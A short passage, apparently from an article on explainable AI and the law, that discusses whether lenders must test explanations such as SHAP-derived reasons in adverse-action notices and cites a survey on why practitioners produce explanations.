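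None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to test an explanation before giving it to the person affected. A lender that reports the wrong reasons may still be breaking the law, because the notice has to give the actual ones. If Alice's bank took the three main reasons in her notice from SHAP, a second run could give three different ones. Legal duties also don't seem to be the main reason people produce explanations, since only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey named compliance with regulations as a goal.
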